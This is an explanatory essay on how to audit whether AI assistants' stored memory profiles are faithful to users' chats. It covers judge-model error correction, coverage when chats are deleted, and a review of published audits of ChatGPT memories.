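People are slower, and they also make mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests and re-examined 344 where a language model had disagreed with the human label and given plausible reasons. They judged 117 of the labels wrong (6.7% of the full set) and another 159 examples ambiguous (9.1%). The real figures may be higher, because they would not have reviewed a wrong label that all four of their models agreed with. Reviewing each example took about four minutes. At that speed, one person would need 33 hours to check 500 claims, though most claims in a profile should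 be quicker to check than these hard cases.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck's from 73.4 to 81.2. Eleven of the 14 tests come from LLM-AggreFact, so judges are probably somewhat better than its leaderboard suggests. However, the cleaning favoured language models, because it only reconsidered labels that a language model had disputed.

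### Validating a judge

Since a judge's error rates vary so much between datasets, the checker should measure them on profile claims. Two or more people label a sample of the claims, using the same messages and rubric as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, each other's labels, or which assistant wrote the profile.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most claims are supported. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of claims as supported, and do so at random. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

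$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 90% of claims, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre. The checker should calculate kappa between the annotators as well as between them and the judge. If the annotators can't agree with each other, the rubric is probably too vague.

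A random sample of 100 claims may contain only a few that the judge rejected. The checker can sample more efficiently by *stratifying*, which means taking a fixed number of claims from each of the judge's labels. But the labels then appear in different proportions in the sample than in the profile, so the checker has to weight the results by each label's share of the profile.

To validate MirageBench's judge, Sun and colleagues took 100 claims from each of the judge's four classes and had one annotator label them blind. The judge and the annotator agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on whether a claim was over-inferred.

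| Judge's label | Share of all claims | Over-inferred, according to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 25.9% | 0 of 100 |
| Reasonable | 32.5% | 14 of 100 |
| Stereotype | 10.5% | 94 of 100 |
| Fabricated | 31.1% | 100 of 100 |

The annotator found over-inference in 208 of the 400 claims, or 52%, but the sample had an artificial mix of classes. Weighted by the classes' real shares, the rate is 0.325 × 14% + 0.105 × 94% + 0.311 × 100%, or about 45.5%. The judge's figure was 41.6%, so it was slightly too lenient by the annotator's standard. Weighting also lowers the share of over-inferred claims that the judge caught from 93% to 90%, because all the claims it missed were in the "reasonable" class, which the sample under-represents.

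Sun and colleagues used only one annotator, and a second might have set a different threshold for what counts as support. Dash and colleagues used two annotators for their ChatGPT memories, but sampled only ten memories with each of the judge's five ratings. Ten is too few to find uncommon mistakes, because even if the judge is right about all ten, its error rate for that rating could still be as high as a quarter.

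### Correcting the error rate

Once the checker knows how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the rate it reports. Two quantities matter. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of supported claims that it accepts. Flagged claims are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

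Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, worked out for medical screening:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 87 are unsupported, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 913 supported claims, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. The checker can use this correction to estimate the overall rate, but not to identify which flags are wrong.

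The same 12% can imply very different rates of unsupported claims, depending on the judge. It would imply that 6.7% of claims are unsupported given GauntletScore's error rates on interview summaries, but 21.7% given decision model A's, even though the two judges' balanced accuracies on that dataset are only 2.4 points apart. Godbole and Jia found a similar effect on the same kind of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.3 points and a version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2, although the two had the same balanced accuracy.

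*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge. If the hypothetical 12% came from 1,000 claims, and people had labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to measure the judge, the interval would run from about 2% to 14%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because false alarms on the many supported claims affect the total more than missed errors do. Under the paper's rule for dividing the labelling, the checker would label about four supported claims for every unsupported one, which would narrow the interval from about 12 points to 10.

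The formula can also give a negative result. If the same judge flagged only 4% of claims, the result would be −1.25%, because false alarms alone should produce about 5%. The profile may contain no unsupported claims, or the specificity estimate may be slightly low.

The formula is useful when the labelled claims come from somewhere else, such as an earlier audit. It works even if the earlier profiles had more or fewer errors, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and assumed the same rates held for 65,704 pairs. If the labelled sample comes from the profiles under audit, weighting it as in the MirageBench example is simpler and doesn't need this assumption.

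*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the assumption fails, using the same error rates for two models could make the better one look clearly worse. The formula's denominator measures how much better the judge is than chance, and the smaller it is, the more any mistake in the error rates distorts the result. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for the model Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Someone comparing ChatGPT's profiles with Claude's should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately on each.

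### Judges that share the writer's assumptions

A judge model similar to the one that wrote the profile may accept its guesses. If the writer model inferred from "my ward shift" that Dana is a nurse, the judge may make the same inference and accept the claim. Using the same model to write and judge the profile is riskier still, since some models in MirageBench flagged far fewer of their own claims than the outside judge did.

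Adding a judge from another company helps, but its errors can overlap with the first judge's. In Do Rosario and Atef's data, Jev and Astra both passed the same 24 of the 198 unsupported claims. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about six or seven. The human annotators may have mislabelled some of the 24, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than it looks.

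Disagreement between models isn't always informative either. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes adding a judge from a second model family to reduce this kind of bias. The new judge kept rejecting claims because of rounded numbers until the researchers changed the prompt.

Changing a detail that shouldn't matter can reveal shared stereotypes. If a judge accepts "nurse" for a user named Dana but rejects it for a user named Daniel with the same messages, it is relying on gender. This test needs no human labels, but it can only find biases someone thinks to test for.

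### When people disagree about a fair inference

Human labels don't resolve every case, because people disagree about what a remark implies. Dash and colleagues describe a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated that claim as weakly supported. Many people would call the claim obvious, though the user could be making a playlist for a friend.

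According to the review in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), work on entailment increasingly treats such disagreement as real variation in how people read a text, and not only as noise. The amount of disagreement depends on the kind of reasoning involved. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) analysed two datasets and found agreement of 88% to 90% when the reasoning concerned something the text didn't mention, and 76% to 78% when it concerned what a speaker implied. Profile claims often depend on judging what a speaker implied.

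Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes, so the corrected rate is only as objective as that rule. A checker can make the choice of rule visible by reporting two rates, one that accepts one-step inferences and one that doesn't. It's also worth reporting how annotators split on disputed claims, such as "three of five annotators accepted this".

The annotators disagree about whether Dana's messages support the claim that she is a nurse. Asking Dana would not settle this, because her answer would only show whether she is a nurse.

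## When no evidence is found: unsupported claims and evidence outside the sample

Dana had mentioned a ward, so the annotators had some evidence to debate for the "nurse" claim. The search found nothing to support the claim that she cares for her diabetic father, which could mean that the claim was invented, that the chat was deleted, or that the search failed. A checker who counts every "not found" claim as an error will overstate the error rate, but will never catch an invention if they excuse all such claims.

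### Sources missing from a chat export

The most obvious missing source is a deleted chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude.

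A memory entry often remains after the user deletes the chat it came from. This is true of saved memories in ChatGPT, so OpenAI advises users who want something forgotten to delete both the memory and the chat. Claude's current entries also remain. But when a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it within 24 hours from Claude's older summary, which a small number of organisations still use. A claim without a source is therefore more suspicious in the older summary than in Claude's current entries.

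Chats can also expire without the user doing anything. Organisations on Claude's Enterprise plan can set a retention period, which Anthropic counts from the last activity in a chat. The period can also cover memory, but Anthropic counts it from Claude's last update to each memory entry, so a chat and its entry may expire at different times.

Under the current rules, temporary chats mostly don't explain why a claim lacks evidence. They neither create nor update memories, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes the same rule for Claude's equivalent. The exception is a temporary ChatGPT conversation that the user later saves, which turns it into a regular chat. If Dana mentioned her father only in an unsaved temporary chat, then either the claim came from another source or the rule failed.

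On most ChatGPT plans, chats outside a private project can draw on the chats inside it, unless the user has chosen project-only memory. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, deleting a project permanently deletes its chats, so a user can remove every source on a subject at once. Claude can now also use a project's memory in chats outside the project, but in late summer 2026 the same Anthropic help page still described each project's memory as a separate space. A checker therefore needs the rules that applied when the assistant wrote the entry, so it's worth saving a dated copy of the help page with the profile.

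Other claims never had a source in a chat:

- **Files.** A CV can support half a dozen claims. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, a member's own export leaves out the contents of uploaded files, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. Some files on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan expire after 48 hours. Files were also behind some of the memories that the judge in Dash and colleagues rated poorly.
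- **Connected apps and account details.** Besides apps such as Gmail, ChatGPT can use the name on the account, even if the user never typed it in a chat.
- **Other products.** Claude also remembers things from tasks in Cowork, where users hand it longer pieces of work.
- **Imports.** Users can paste another assistant's memories into a box in Claude's settings, and Claude turns the text into entries, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains. The original evidence stays with the other company.
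- **Edits.** A user's own correction is excellent evidence, but it may leave no message behind, and Anthropic's audit logs for Enterprise plans do not record members' edits.

If ChatGPT invented a claim about a user and the user imported it by pasting it into Claude, the claim is faithful in Claude's profile because the pasted text is part of the evidence Claude had. The claim is still invented, and Claude's profile may not show that.

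Even an ordinary export may be incomplete or unavailable. Members of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise workspaces cannot export their own data, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. OpenAI says that merging a personal account into a Business workspace also moves its memories and conversations, so the user would need to export them first. An organisation's export from Claude omits anything that members or retention settings had already deleted, according to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*. The checker's own software can also cut evidence. For one of their measures, Dash and colleagues kept only the most recent 8,000 tokens of context, which shortened up to 14% of samples.

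The sample can also include chats that the profile could not have drawn on. If a Claude user turns memory off for one chat, the chat stays in the history, but Claude saves nothing from it. Evidence in that chat suggests that the claim is true, but the entry can't have been based on it.

### Absent means false, or absent means unknown

The two simplest ways to interpret a missing record are what database researchers call the *closed-world assumption*, that whatever is missing is false, and the *open-world assumption*, that it is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database that lists Marie Curie only as a citizen of Poland. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no", which is correct, and the open-world answer is "unknown".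 But the closed-world assumption also gives "no" for France, and she was a French citizen.

The closed-world assumption works well for a company's list of employees, which should include everyone who works there, but a chat export may be incomplete. The open-world assumption is safer, but a checker who relied on it alone could never conclude that a claim has no source.

Fact-checking researchers ran into the same problem. FEVER, a 2018 dataset, labels claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info", using Wikipedia as evidence. The last label is an earlier form of "not found". It's a final answer in FEVER because the task covers only Wikipedia, whereas a memory profile can rest on material outside the sample.

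Razniewski and colleagues discuss the compromise of declaring certain parts of the records complete and applying the closed-world assumption only to those. Suppose a user has deleted nothing since June, connected no apps and imported nothing. If Claude wrote an entry during a chat in July, its source should be in the export, so a failed search is strong evidence against the claim. An entry from March might have come from a chat the user deleted in April, so a failed search is much weaker evidence.

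### From the not-found rate to the error rate

Often nobody can confirm that any part of the history is complete. The checker can then estimate how many supported claims would still be marked "not found". Let $u$ be the share of claims that are not found, $c$ the coverage, $r$ the retrieval recall, and $f$ the share of claims that are truly unsupported. The estimate excludes contradicted claims and assumes for now that the judge makes no mistakes, so no unsupported claim is marked as supported.

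A claim then gets the verdict "supported" only if it has support in the full history, the evidence is in the sample, and the search finds it:

$$1 - u = (1 - f)\,c\,r$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = 1 - \frac{1 - u}{c\,r}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of $cr$. The checker can adapt the confidence interval from Lee and colleagues to it, given an estimate of $cr$ and the uncertainty of that estimate.

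All the numbers in the rest of this section are invented, except where they come from a named source. Suppose a check of 1,000 claims leaves 30% not found, with a coverage of 0.85 and a retrieval recall of 0.95. Then $cr$ is 0.8075, and $f = 1 - 0.70/0.8075$, or about 0.13. The 1,000 claims divide up like this:

| What happened | Claims | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, and the search found the evidence | 700 | Supported |
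| Supported, but the evidence is outside the sample | 130 | Not found |
| Supported, but the search missed the evidence | 37 | Not found |
| Unsupported | 133 | Not found |

Only 133 of the 300 not-found claims (about 44%) are unsupported, so calling a claim unfaithful just because no evidence was found would be wrong more often than right.

The result depends heavily on coverage, which is usually the least certain of the inputs. Here is the same check with other values of $c$:

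| Coverage | Unsupported share of all claims | Unsupported share of not-found claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 26% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 6% |

In this range, a mistake of one percentage point in coverage changes the estimated error rate by about one point. If 30% of the claims in each of two assistants' profiles are not found, one assistant could have almost three times as many unsupported claims as the other because its users delete less. Fiedler's warning about using the same error rates for two models also applies here.

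When the checker has no estimate of coverage, it can only give a range for $f$. If $cr$ is 1, every not-found claim is unsupported and $f$ equals $u$, which is the closed-world answer. If $cr$ is as low as $1 - u$, every not-found claim has support somewhere and $f$ is zero. In the example, $cr$ could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1, so any error rate from 0% to 30% fits the results.

Measuring retrieval recall with planted facts lowers the top of this range a little. If $r$ is 0.95, the error rate is at most 26%, because coverage can't be above 1. Raising the bottom of the range requires a minimum for coverage. If the user's habits make it safe to assume coverage is at least 0.80, the error rate is at least 8%.

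At a coverage of 0.70, the formula would give a negative error rate. This would mean that either the coverage estimate is too low or some unsupported claims were wrongly counted as supported. The second problem also affects results that look reasonable. If the judge wrongly accepted a tenth of the unsupported claims in the original example, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not 13%.

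### Facts that come up more than once

Coverage varies between claims, because a fact that comes up in many chats is harder to lose. If a fact appears in $k$ chats, and each chat is in the sample with probability $s$, independently of the others, then

$$c = 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

With $s = 0.6$, coverage is 60% for a fact from one chat, 84% for a fact from two, and 99% for a fact from five. Putting the average number of chats into this formula overstates coverage. Suppose half the claims come from one chat each and half from five. The average is three chats, which gives 94%, but the true coverage is about 79%. Nearly all the supported claims whose evidence is missing are ones the user mentioned only once.

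This affects how to read a single "not found". Suppose 13% of the claims in a profile are unsupported, with $s$ still at 0.6 and $r$ at 0.95. If the search finds nothing for a claim that would normally come up only once, such as the name of a childhood school, the claim has about a 26% chance of being unsupported. For something the user would probably have mentioned in five chats, the chance is about 72%. Estimating how often someone would mention a fact is guesswork, but it's better than treating all missing claims alike.

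The formula's weak point is its assumption that chats are deleted independently. People may delete everything about an illness or a break-up in one evening, or delete a project with ten chats on the same subject. In that case, ten chats are hardly more likely than one to leave any evidence behind, and the formula gives a coverage that is much too high for the subjects people are most likely to delete.

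An old export can help estimate $s$. If a user's January export contains 400 chats, and 240 of them are also in the September export, then 60% of those chats have survived. Razniewski and colleagues describe related methods, which use the overlap between two samples to estimate how much both miss. The 60% is probably too high for the whole history, since it excludes any chats the user deleted before January. The old export also contains the 160 chats that have since disappeared, and searching them directly is more useful than any estimate.

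### Dating the entry

The formula estimates how many not-found claims are unsupported but can't show which ones. To identify them, the checker has to look at individual entries, and it helps most to know when the assistant wrote each one.

Finding the evidence for ChatGPT's older saved memories can take little searching. The model saves a memory by calling a tool, and the conversation data include that call. Dash and colleagues traced each call back to the user's message just before it. But this method starts from chats that still exist, so it misses any memory whose chat the user had deleted. The audit can therefore measure how well memories match their surviving sources, but not how many memories no longer have one.

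When the export has no such link, the checker can try to date the entry and compare that date with the chats in the sample. Some ChatGPT plans include a version history for saved memories, and Gemini's memory page has a history of changes. If Dana normally used the assistant every day, and her export has no chats from the three days around the entry, she has probably deleted something from that period. If all the chats from those days seem to be there and none of them mentions her father, the claim looks much more doubtful.

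A gap in the dates doesn't show what the missing chats contained. Dates are also less informative for summaries that the system rewrites in the background, because a sentence written in May may be based on a chat from February. For an imported entry, the import date doesn't show when the original conversation took place. Anthropic's suggested prompt for exporting memories from another assistant therefore asks for the date that assistant saved each one, if available.

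### Hiding part of a complete history

Coverage can be measured directly if someone's history is complete, for example because a tester used a new account for six months and deleted nothing. The checker runs the whole check on the complete history, then hides some of the chats and runs it again. The ratio between the shares of claims found is the coverage of the reduced sample:

$$\frac{1 - u_{\text{reduced}}}{1 - u_{\text{complete}}} = \frac{(1 - f)\,c\,r}{(1 - f)\,r} = c$$

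The error rate and the retrieval recall cancel out, as long as the search works equally well on both versions of the history. If the checker finds evidence for 824 of 1,000 claims in the complete history, and for 700 after 30% of the chats are hidden, coverage is 700/824, or about 0.85.

The result depends on which chats the checker hides. Hiding random chats tests the optimistic case, while hiding whole subjects or projects is closer to how people delete chats. Running both tests would give a rough range. Neither can measure how much a particular user has deleted, and a tester who writes chats for an experiment may repeat facts more or less often than other people do.

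Dash and colleagues gave their judge increasing amounts of material. The average support rating was 3.4 out of 5 when the judge had only the message that triggered the memory, and 4.11 when it also had the user's earlier messages from that conversation. So a checker who looks only at the triggering message will underestimate how well many memories are supported.

Adding the memories from the user's other conversations raised the average again, to 4.25. Part of this increase may be spurious, because these were stored memories rather than the conversations themselves, so an earlier mistake could count as evidence for a later entry that repeated it.

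### Rebuilding the profile from the sample

Another test is to run a memory system on the sample and see whether it produces the same claim. If a new run on Dana's surviving chats also produces "Dana is a vegetarian", the original entry probably came from the dinner request, and there's no need to suppose that a deleted chat contained better evidence. This is the best test for over-inference because it shows how an assistant could have got from the available messages to the claim.

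A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the claim may fail to appear if its source is outside the sample or if the model selects different details in the new run. Repeating the run several times helps with the second problem. The system used for the test also differs from the original. Dash and colleagues trained or prompted three open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, and the memories they produced had only about 60% semantic similarity to the real ones. For Claude, a checker can't avoid this difference by loading the chats into a new account, because Anthropic doesn't allow users to import exported data into another personal account.

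ChatGPT users may be able to run the test with OpenAI's own software. They can delete the contents of the memory summary and turn memory off, which leaves their chats in place. When they turn memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. If a claim comes back, its source, or something that suggests it, is still there. The user should save a copy of the old profile beforehand, delete any separate saved memories, and disconnect apps such as Gmail so that the new profile doesn't draw on them. Deletions can take time to take effect, so a claim that returns within hours doesn't prove much. Most people also won't want to erase a working profile just to audit it.

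### Asking the user

Users are the only people who might remember a missing source, but their answers need interpretation. The question "Is it true that you look after your father?" checks whether the claim is true, not whether it is faithful to the conversations. The answer may also be evidence about faithfulness, depending on how specific the claim is.

Take a claim that would be right for only 2% of users if the assistant had guessed it, and another that would be right for 90%. Suppose that 44% of not-found claims are unsupported, as in the example above, and that 95% of supported claims are true. These are the probabilities that the claim is unsupported once the user has answered:

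| Claim | User confirms it | User denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ("has a diabetic father") | 2% | 94% |
| Generic ("enjoys music") | 43% | 61% |

If the user confirms a specific claim, it almost certainly had a source, because nobody would guess it by luck. Confirming a generic claim provides almost no evidence that it had one. Without the user's confirmation, specificity is weak evidence of a source, because language models often invent specific details. The recommendation letters in MirageBench were full of them.

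The table assumes that the assistant guesses blindly, which it often doesn't. "Nurse" would be right for only a small share of all users, but for a much larger share of those who mention a ward shift. If Dana confirmed that she's a nurse, a good guess would explain the correct claim about as well as a deleted statement would. This test is reliable only for claims that nothing else in the profile or the sample suggests.

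It's also worth asking users whether they have deleted chats, removed a project, uploaded documents, connected an email account, imported memories or edited the profile. People probably remember doing these things better than they remember what they typed in a particular chat. These questions should come before the user sees the claim, since someone who has just read "cares for her diabetic father" may easily believe that they once wrote it.

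ChatGPT users can also ask a question whose answer should draw on the claim, such as what to cook for their father, and then open the Sources list below the answer. The list may include an email or file that nobody had thought to search. If it shows only a saved memory, the user has just found the entry being checked again. The list may be incomplete, so the claim could still come from an email that isn't shown.

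### Dana's father

Suppose the version history shows that the words about Dana's father first appeared on 14 May. Dana used the assistant nearly every day that spring, but her export contains nothing from 13 to 16 May. In five attempts to rebuild the profile from the remaining chats, "vegetarian" appears three times and a father never appears. Before seeing the claim, Dana says she has no connected apps, has never imported anything, and deleted several chats in early summer because they were about family matters. After seeing it, she confirms that her father has diabetes and she looks after him.

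Dana deleted the family chats together, so the lack of any mention of caring for a parent in the remaining chats is only weak evidence against the claim. Without the deletions it would be strong evidence, because someone who cares for a parent would probably mention it in months of daily chats. The assistant is unlikely to have guessed the diabetes, and nothing in the surviving chats hints at it. Most likely, she wrote about it in mid-May and later deleted the chat.

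The verdict is still "not found" because the sample contains no evidence, but the checker can add that the source was probably deleted. Changing the verdict to "supported" would confuse what Dana says now with what the assistant had in May.

It also makes sense to split the claim here, because its two halves deserve different amounts of confidence. The diabetes almost certainly had a source in the conversations, but "cares for" may not have. If Dana asked only how to store her dad's insulin, the assistant could have guessed, correctly, that she was looking after him. We can't tell from her confirmation whether the assistant guessed this or she wrote it, and the chat that would show which is gone.

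## What audits of memory profiles have measured

Tracing one claim about Dana's father took an export, a version history, five rebuilds and an interview. An audit of many users can't go into that much detail. Researchers also first have to get the profiles and chats, which companies don't publish. They usually do this through *data donation*, in which users ask a company for a copy of their own data and share it with a study. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to that copy.

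*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash and colleagues, February 2026) appears to be the only published audit that compares real users' stored entries with the messages behind them. It used donated data and found that most of ChatGPT's entries were reasonably well supported by those messages. The paper's less prominent results are better evidence of this than its headline figure of 84%, which measures something other than support.

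### The donors and their memories

The 80 donors came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. Nearly three quarters were men. A third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Fifteen had no saved memories, and the other 65 had 2,050 in total.

Donation gives researchers real conversations, which synthetic tests such as HaluMem lack. But people willing to donate their chats may not be typical users, and they can delete embarrassing chats first. Anonymising the chats to protect donors can also remove evidence needed to check a profile. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed a larger collection of chats in which software had replaced names and places with generic labels. Dana's train request would no longer contain "Leeds", so nobody could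 check where the profile got her city.

Dash and colleagues searched the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found such words before 84 memories (4%), so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without a request. However, a keyword search would wrongly count "How do I store dates in a database?" as a request and miss "From now on, answer in Italian". The trigger words listed in the paper are also all English, although 30 of the 65 donors with memories mainly used other languages. Zaman and Hoque searched in several languages and allowed for typos, and their figure for unrequested memories was similar, at 95.4%.

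An entry can be faithful even if the user didn't ask for it. If a user writes "I'm vegetarian" while asking for a recipe, ChatGPT can save that accurately without being told to. But because users didn't request 96% of entries, the model nearly always decides what to keep as well as how to word it.

About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Of these, 73% mentioned a desire and only 14% an emotion. Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT tends to save lasting information rather than passing moods, but they didn't measure how long the desires or emotions lasted, and a desire can be as short-lived as a mood. For example, the memory that a user "has expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life" could reflect a settled plan or a passing mood.

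### 84% of the words

The study compared each memory with four amounts of material, from the single message that triggered it to what the paper calls the full user history:

| Material | Words of the memory found in it | Judge's average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering message | 47% | 3.40 |
| Plus the user's earlier messages in that chat | 63% | 4.11 |
| Plus memories already saved from that chat | 70% | 4.11 |
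| Plus memories from the user's other chats | 84% | 4.25 |

The middle column gives the average word overlap. For a memory $m$ and material $C$, it is

$$\text{overlap}(m, C) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also appear in } C}{\text{number of words in } m}$$

The 84% is, by the paper's definition, the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the material. The abstract instead presents it as the share of memories that are directly grounded in what the user wrote.

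Word overlap with a user's message is very different from faithfulness to it. If a user writes "my sister is a nurse" and ChatGPT saves "User is a nurse", three of the memory's four words (75%) appear in the message, but the memory is about the wrong person. If the user writes "I'm a nurse", the memory "User works in healthcare" would be faithful even though it shares no words with the message.

Adding earlier memories to the material makes the measure even less informative. The message "Give me bands like Nirvana" contains only one of the three words in the memory "User likes Nirvana". If ChatGPT had previously saved "User likes hiking", adding that memory would supply the other two words and raise the overlap to 100%, even though liking hiking is no evidence of liking Nirvana.

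Some of the rise from 63% to 84% probably comes from stock phrases that the memories share, since many of them start with "User". The judge's ratings support this, because adding the memories from the same chat raised the overlap by seven points but left the average rating at 4.11.

Dash and colleagues also compared embeddings and found a similarity of at least 0.51 with every amount of material. Embeddings mostly show whether two texts are about the same subject, so they are also poor at distinguishing facts about the user from facts about the user's sister. Of the three measures, only the judge's ratings assess support directly.

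### How many memories lacked support

The judge was GPT-4o. It read the user's messages, any earlier memories and the new memory, and chose one of five ratings. With the most material, the results were:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Of the 2,050 memories, 9% (about 185) lacked support if logical inferences count as support, and 23% did if they don't. Both figures are for whole memories, so a memory with four supported claims and one unsupported claim still got a single rating.

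Some of the 9% were probably faithful to the conversations. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The judge rated this memory as unsupported because it had no access to the file, which was presumably a CV with the name at the top. The judge also had no access to ChatGPT's replies. Another user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to "something more interesting", and ChatGPT saved the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message doesn't mention fashion, so the idea almost certainly came from ChatGPT's reply. The judge rated the memory as weakly supported, but it may be an accurate record of a change to a fictional character.

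The "full user history" also left out the text of the user's other chats. It contained only the user's messages in the current chat and the memories from other chats. If Dana had mentioned her job in a March chat and ChatGPT saved it in an April chat, the judge would not have seen the March message. In the coverage formula, $c$ was therefore below 1 by an unknown amount, which makes the 9% too high.

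Other features of the study make its estimate of unsupported memories too low. Earlier memories counted as evidence, so an old mistake could support a new one. Dash and colleagues also chose GPT-4o as the judge partly because the donors had been talking to it, so it may have accepted the same guesses that the model made when writing the memories.

The judge also didn't rate scope or date separately. It gave full marks to a memory that the user "has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The user had said almost exactly that, so the memory is faithful, but it is unlikely to still be current or useful six months later.

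Two annotators checked 50 memories by hand and agreed with the judge 93.7% of the time on average, but 50 is too few to settle how these errors balance out. Only 20 of the 50 had one of the top two ratings, which cover 77% of all memories. Even if the annotators had agreed with the judge on all 20, the judge could still have been wrong about roughly one in seven memories with those ratings, which would add 11 percentage points to the 9%.

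A reasonable estimate is that one in ten of ChatGPT's old saved memories was unsupported, though the true rate could plausibly be half or twice that. This estimate is much lower than the 41.6% that Sun and colleagues found in MirageBench, where the tasks invited models to invent details. It excludes memories whose chats the donors had deleted.

### Larger collections

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (June 2026) describes a much larger set of memories, 12,112 from 766 users in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan, but nobody has published a check of them against the chats. GPT-5 labelled each memory for content such as personal data, health, finances and other people. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Another 5.8% contained identifying details about people other than the user, such as children, spouses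 and colleagues. Those would be worth checking for facts that ChatGPT attributed to the wrong person.

The labels describe the content of the memories, and "User is a nurse" reads the same whether the user said so or the model guessed. However, one label recorded whether each memory was stated or inferred, and a second pass looked for contradictions between a user's memories. These two steps come closest to checking faithfulness, but the post reports no results for either. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10, and Garimella writes that the results "may not be fully correct".

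The post also draws conclusions about users from their memories. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, 78 showed signs of relying on ChatGPT for financial advice. But this finding depends on the memories being accurate, which an audit would need to establish.

Zaman and Hoque appear to have used data from the same 766 people, with memories grouped by conversation into 7,051 logs. They found that users had asked for something to be remembered in 4.6% of these conversations, or about 327. Garimella found signs of a request in only 0.6% of memories, or about 73. The figures probably differ because Zaman and Hoque searched the users' messages, whereas a memory's own text rarely shows whether anyone asked for it.

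They also argue that ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into permanent traits. One of their examples is a memory that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", saved after a question about a passing illness. This is a believable case of overgeneralisation, but they don't count how often it happens. Their totals also don't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps the most sensitive health details. Symptoms made up 16.0% of the health disclosures in the chats and 4.3% of those in the memories. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness and addiction, made up 8.1% and 4.7%. The proportion with a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6% in both the chats and the memories.

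The researchers instructed their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to assume that anyone who mentions a symptom, drug or lab result is describing their own health unless the user explicitly says otherwise. This is itself an over-inference. If Dana had asked only "How should insulin be stored?", the judge would have counted the question as a disclosure about Dana. The assumption may be a sensible precaution in a privacy study, but a check of faithfulness would need the opposite instruction.

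### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI has tested its own memory systems on three goals. Its *Dreaming* post compares the saved memories of 2024, the combination of saved memories and early dreaming in 2025, and the new system of 2026, all on paid plans. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the last two:

| Goal | 2025 | 2026 |
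|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

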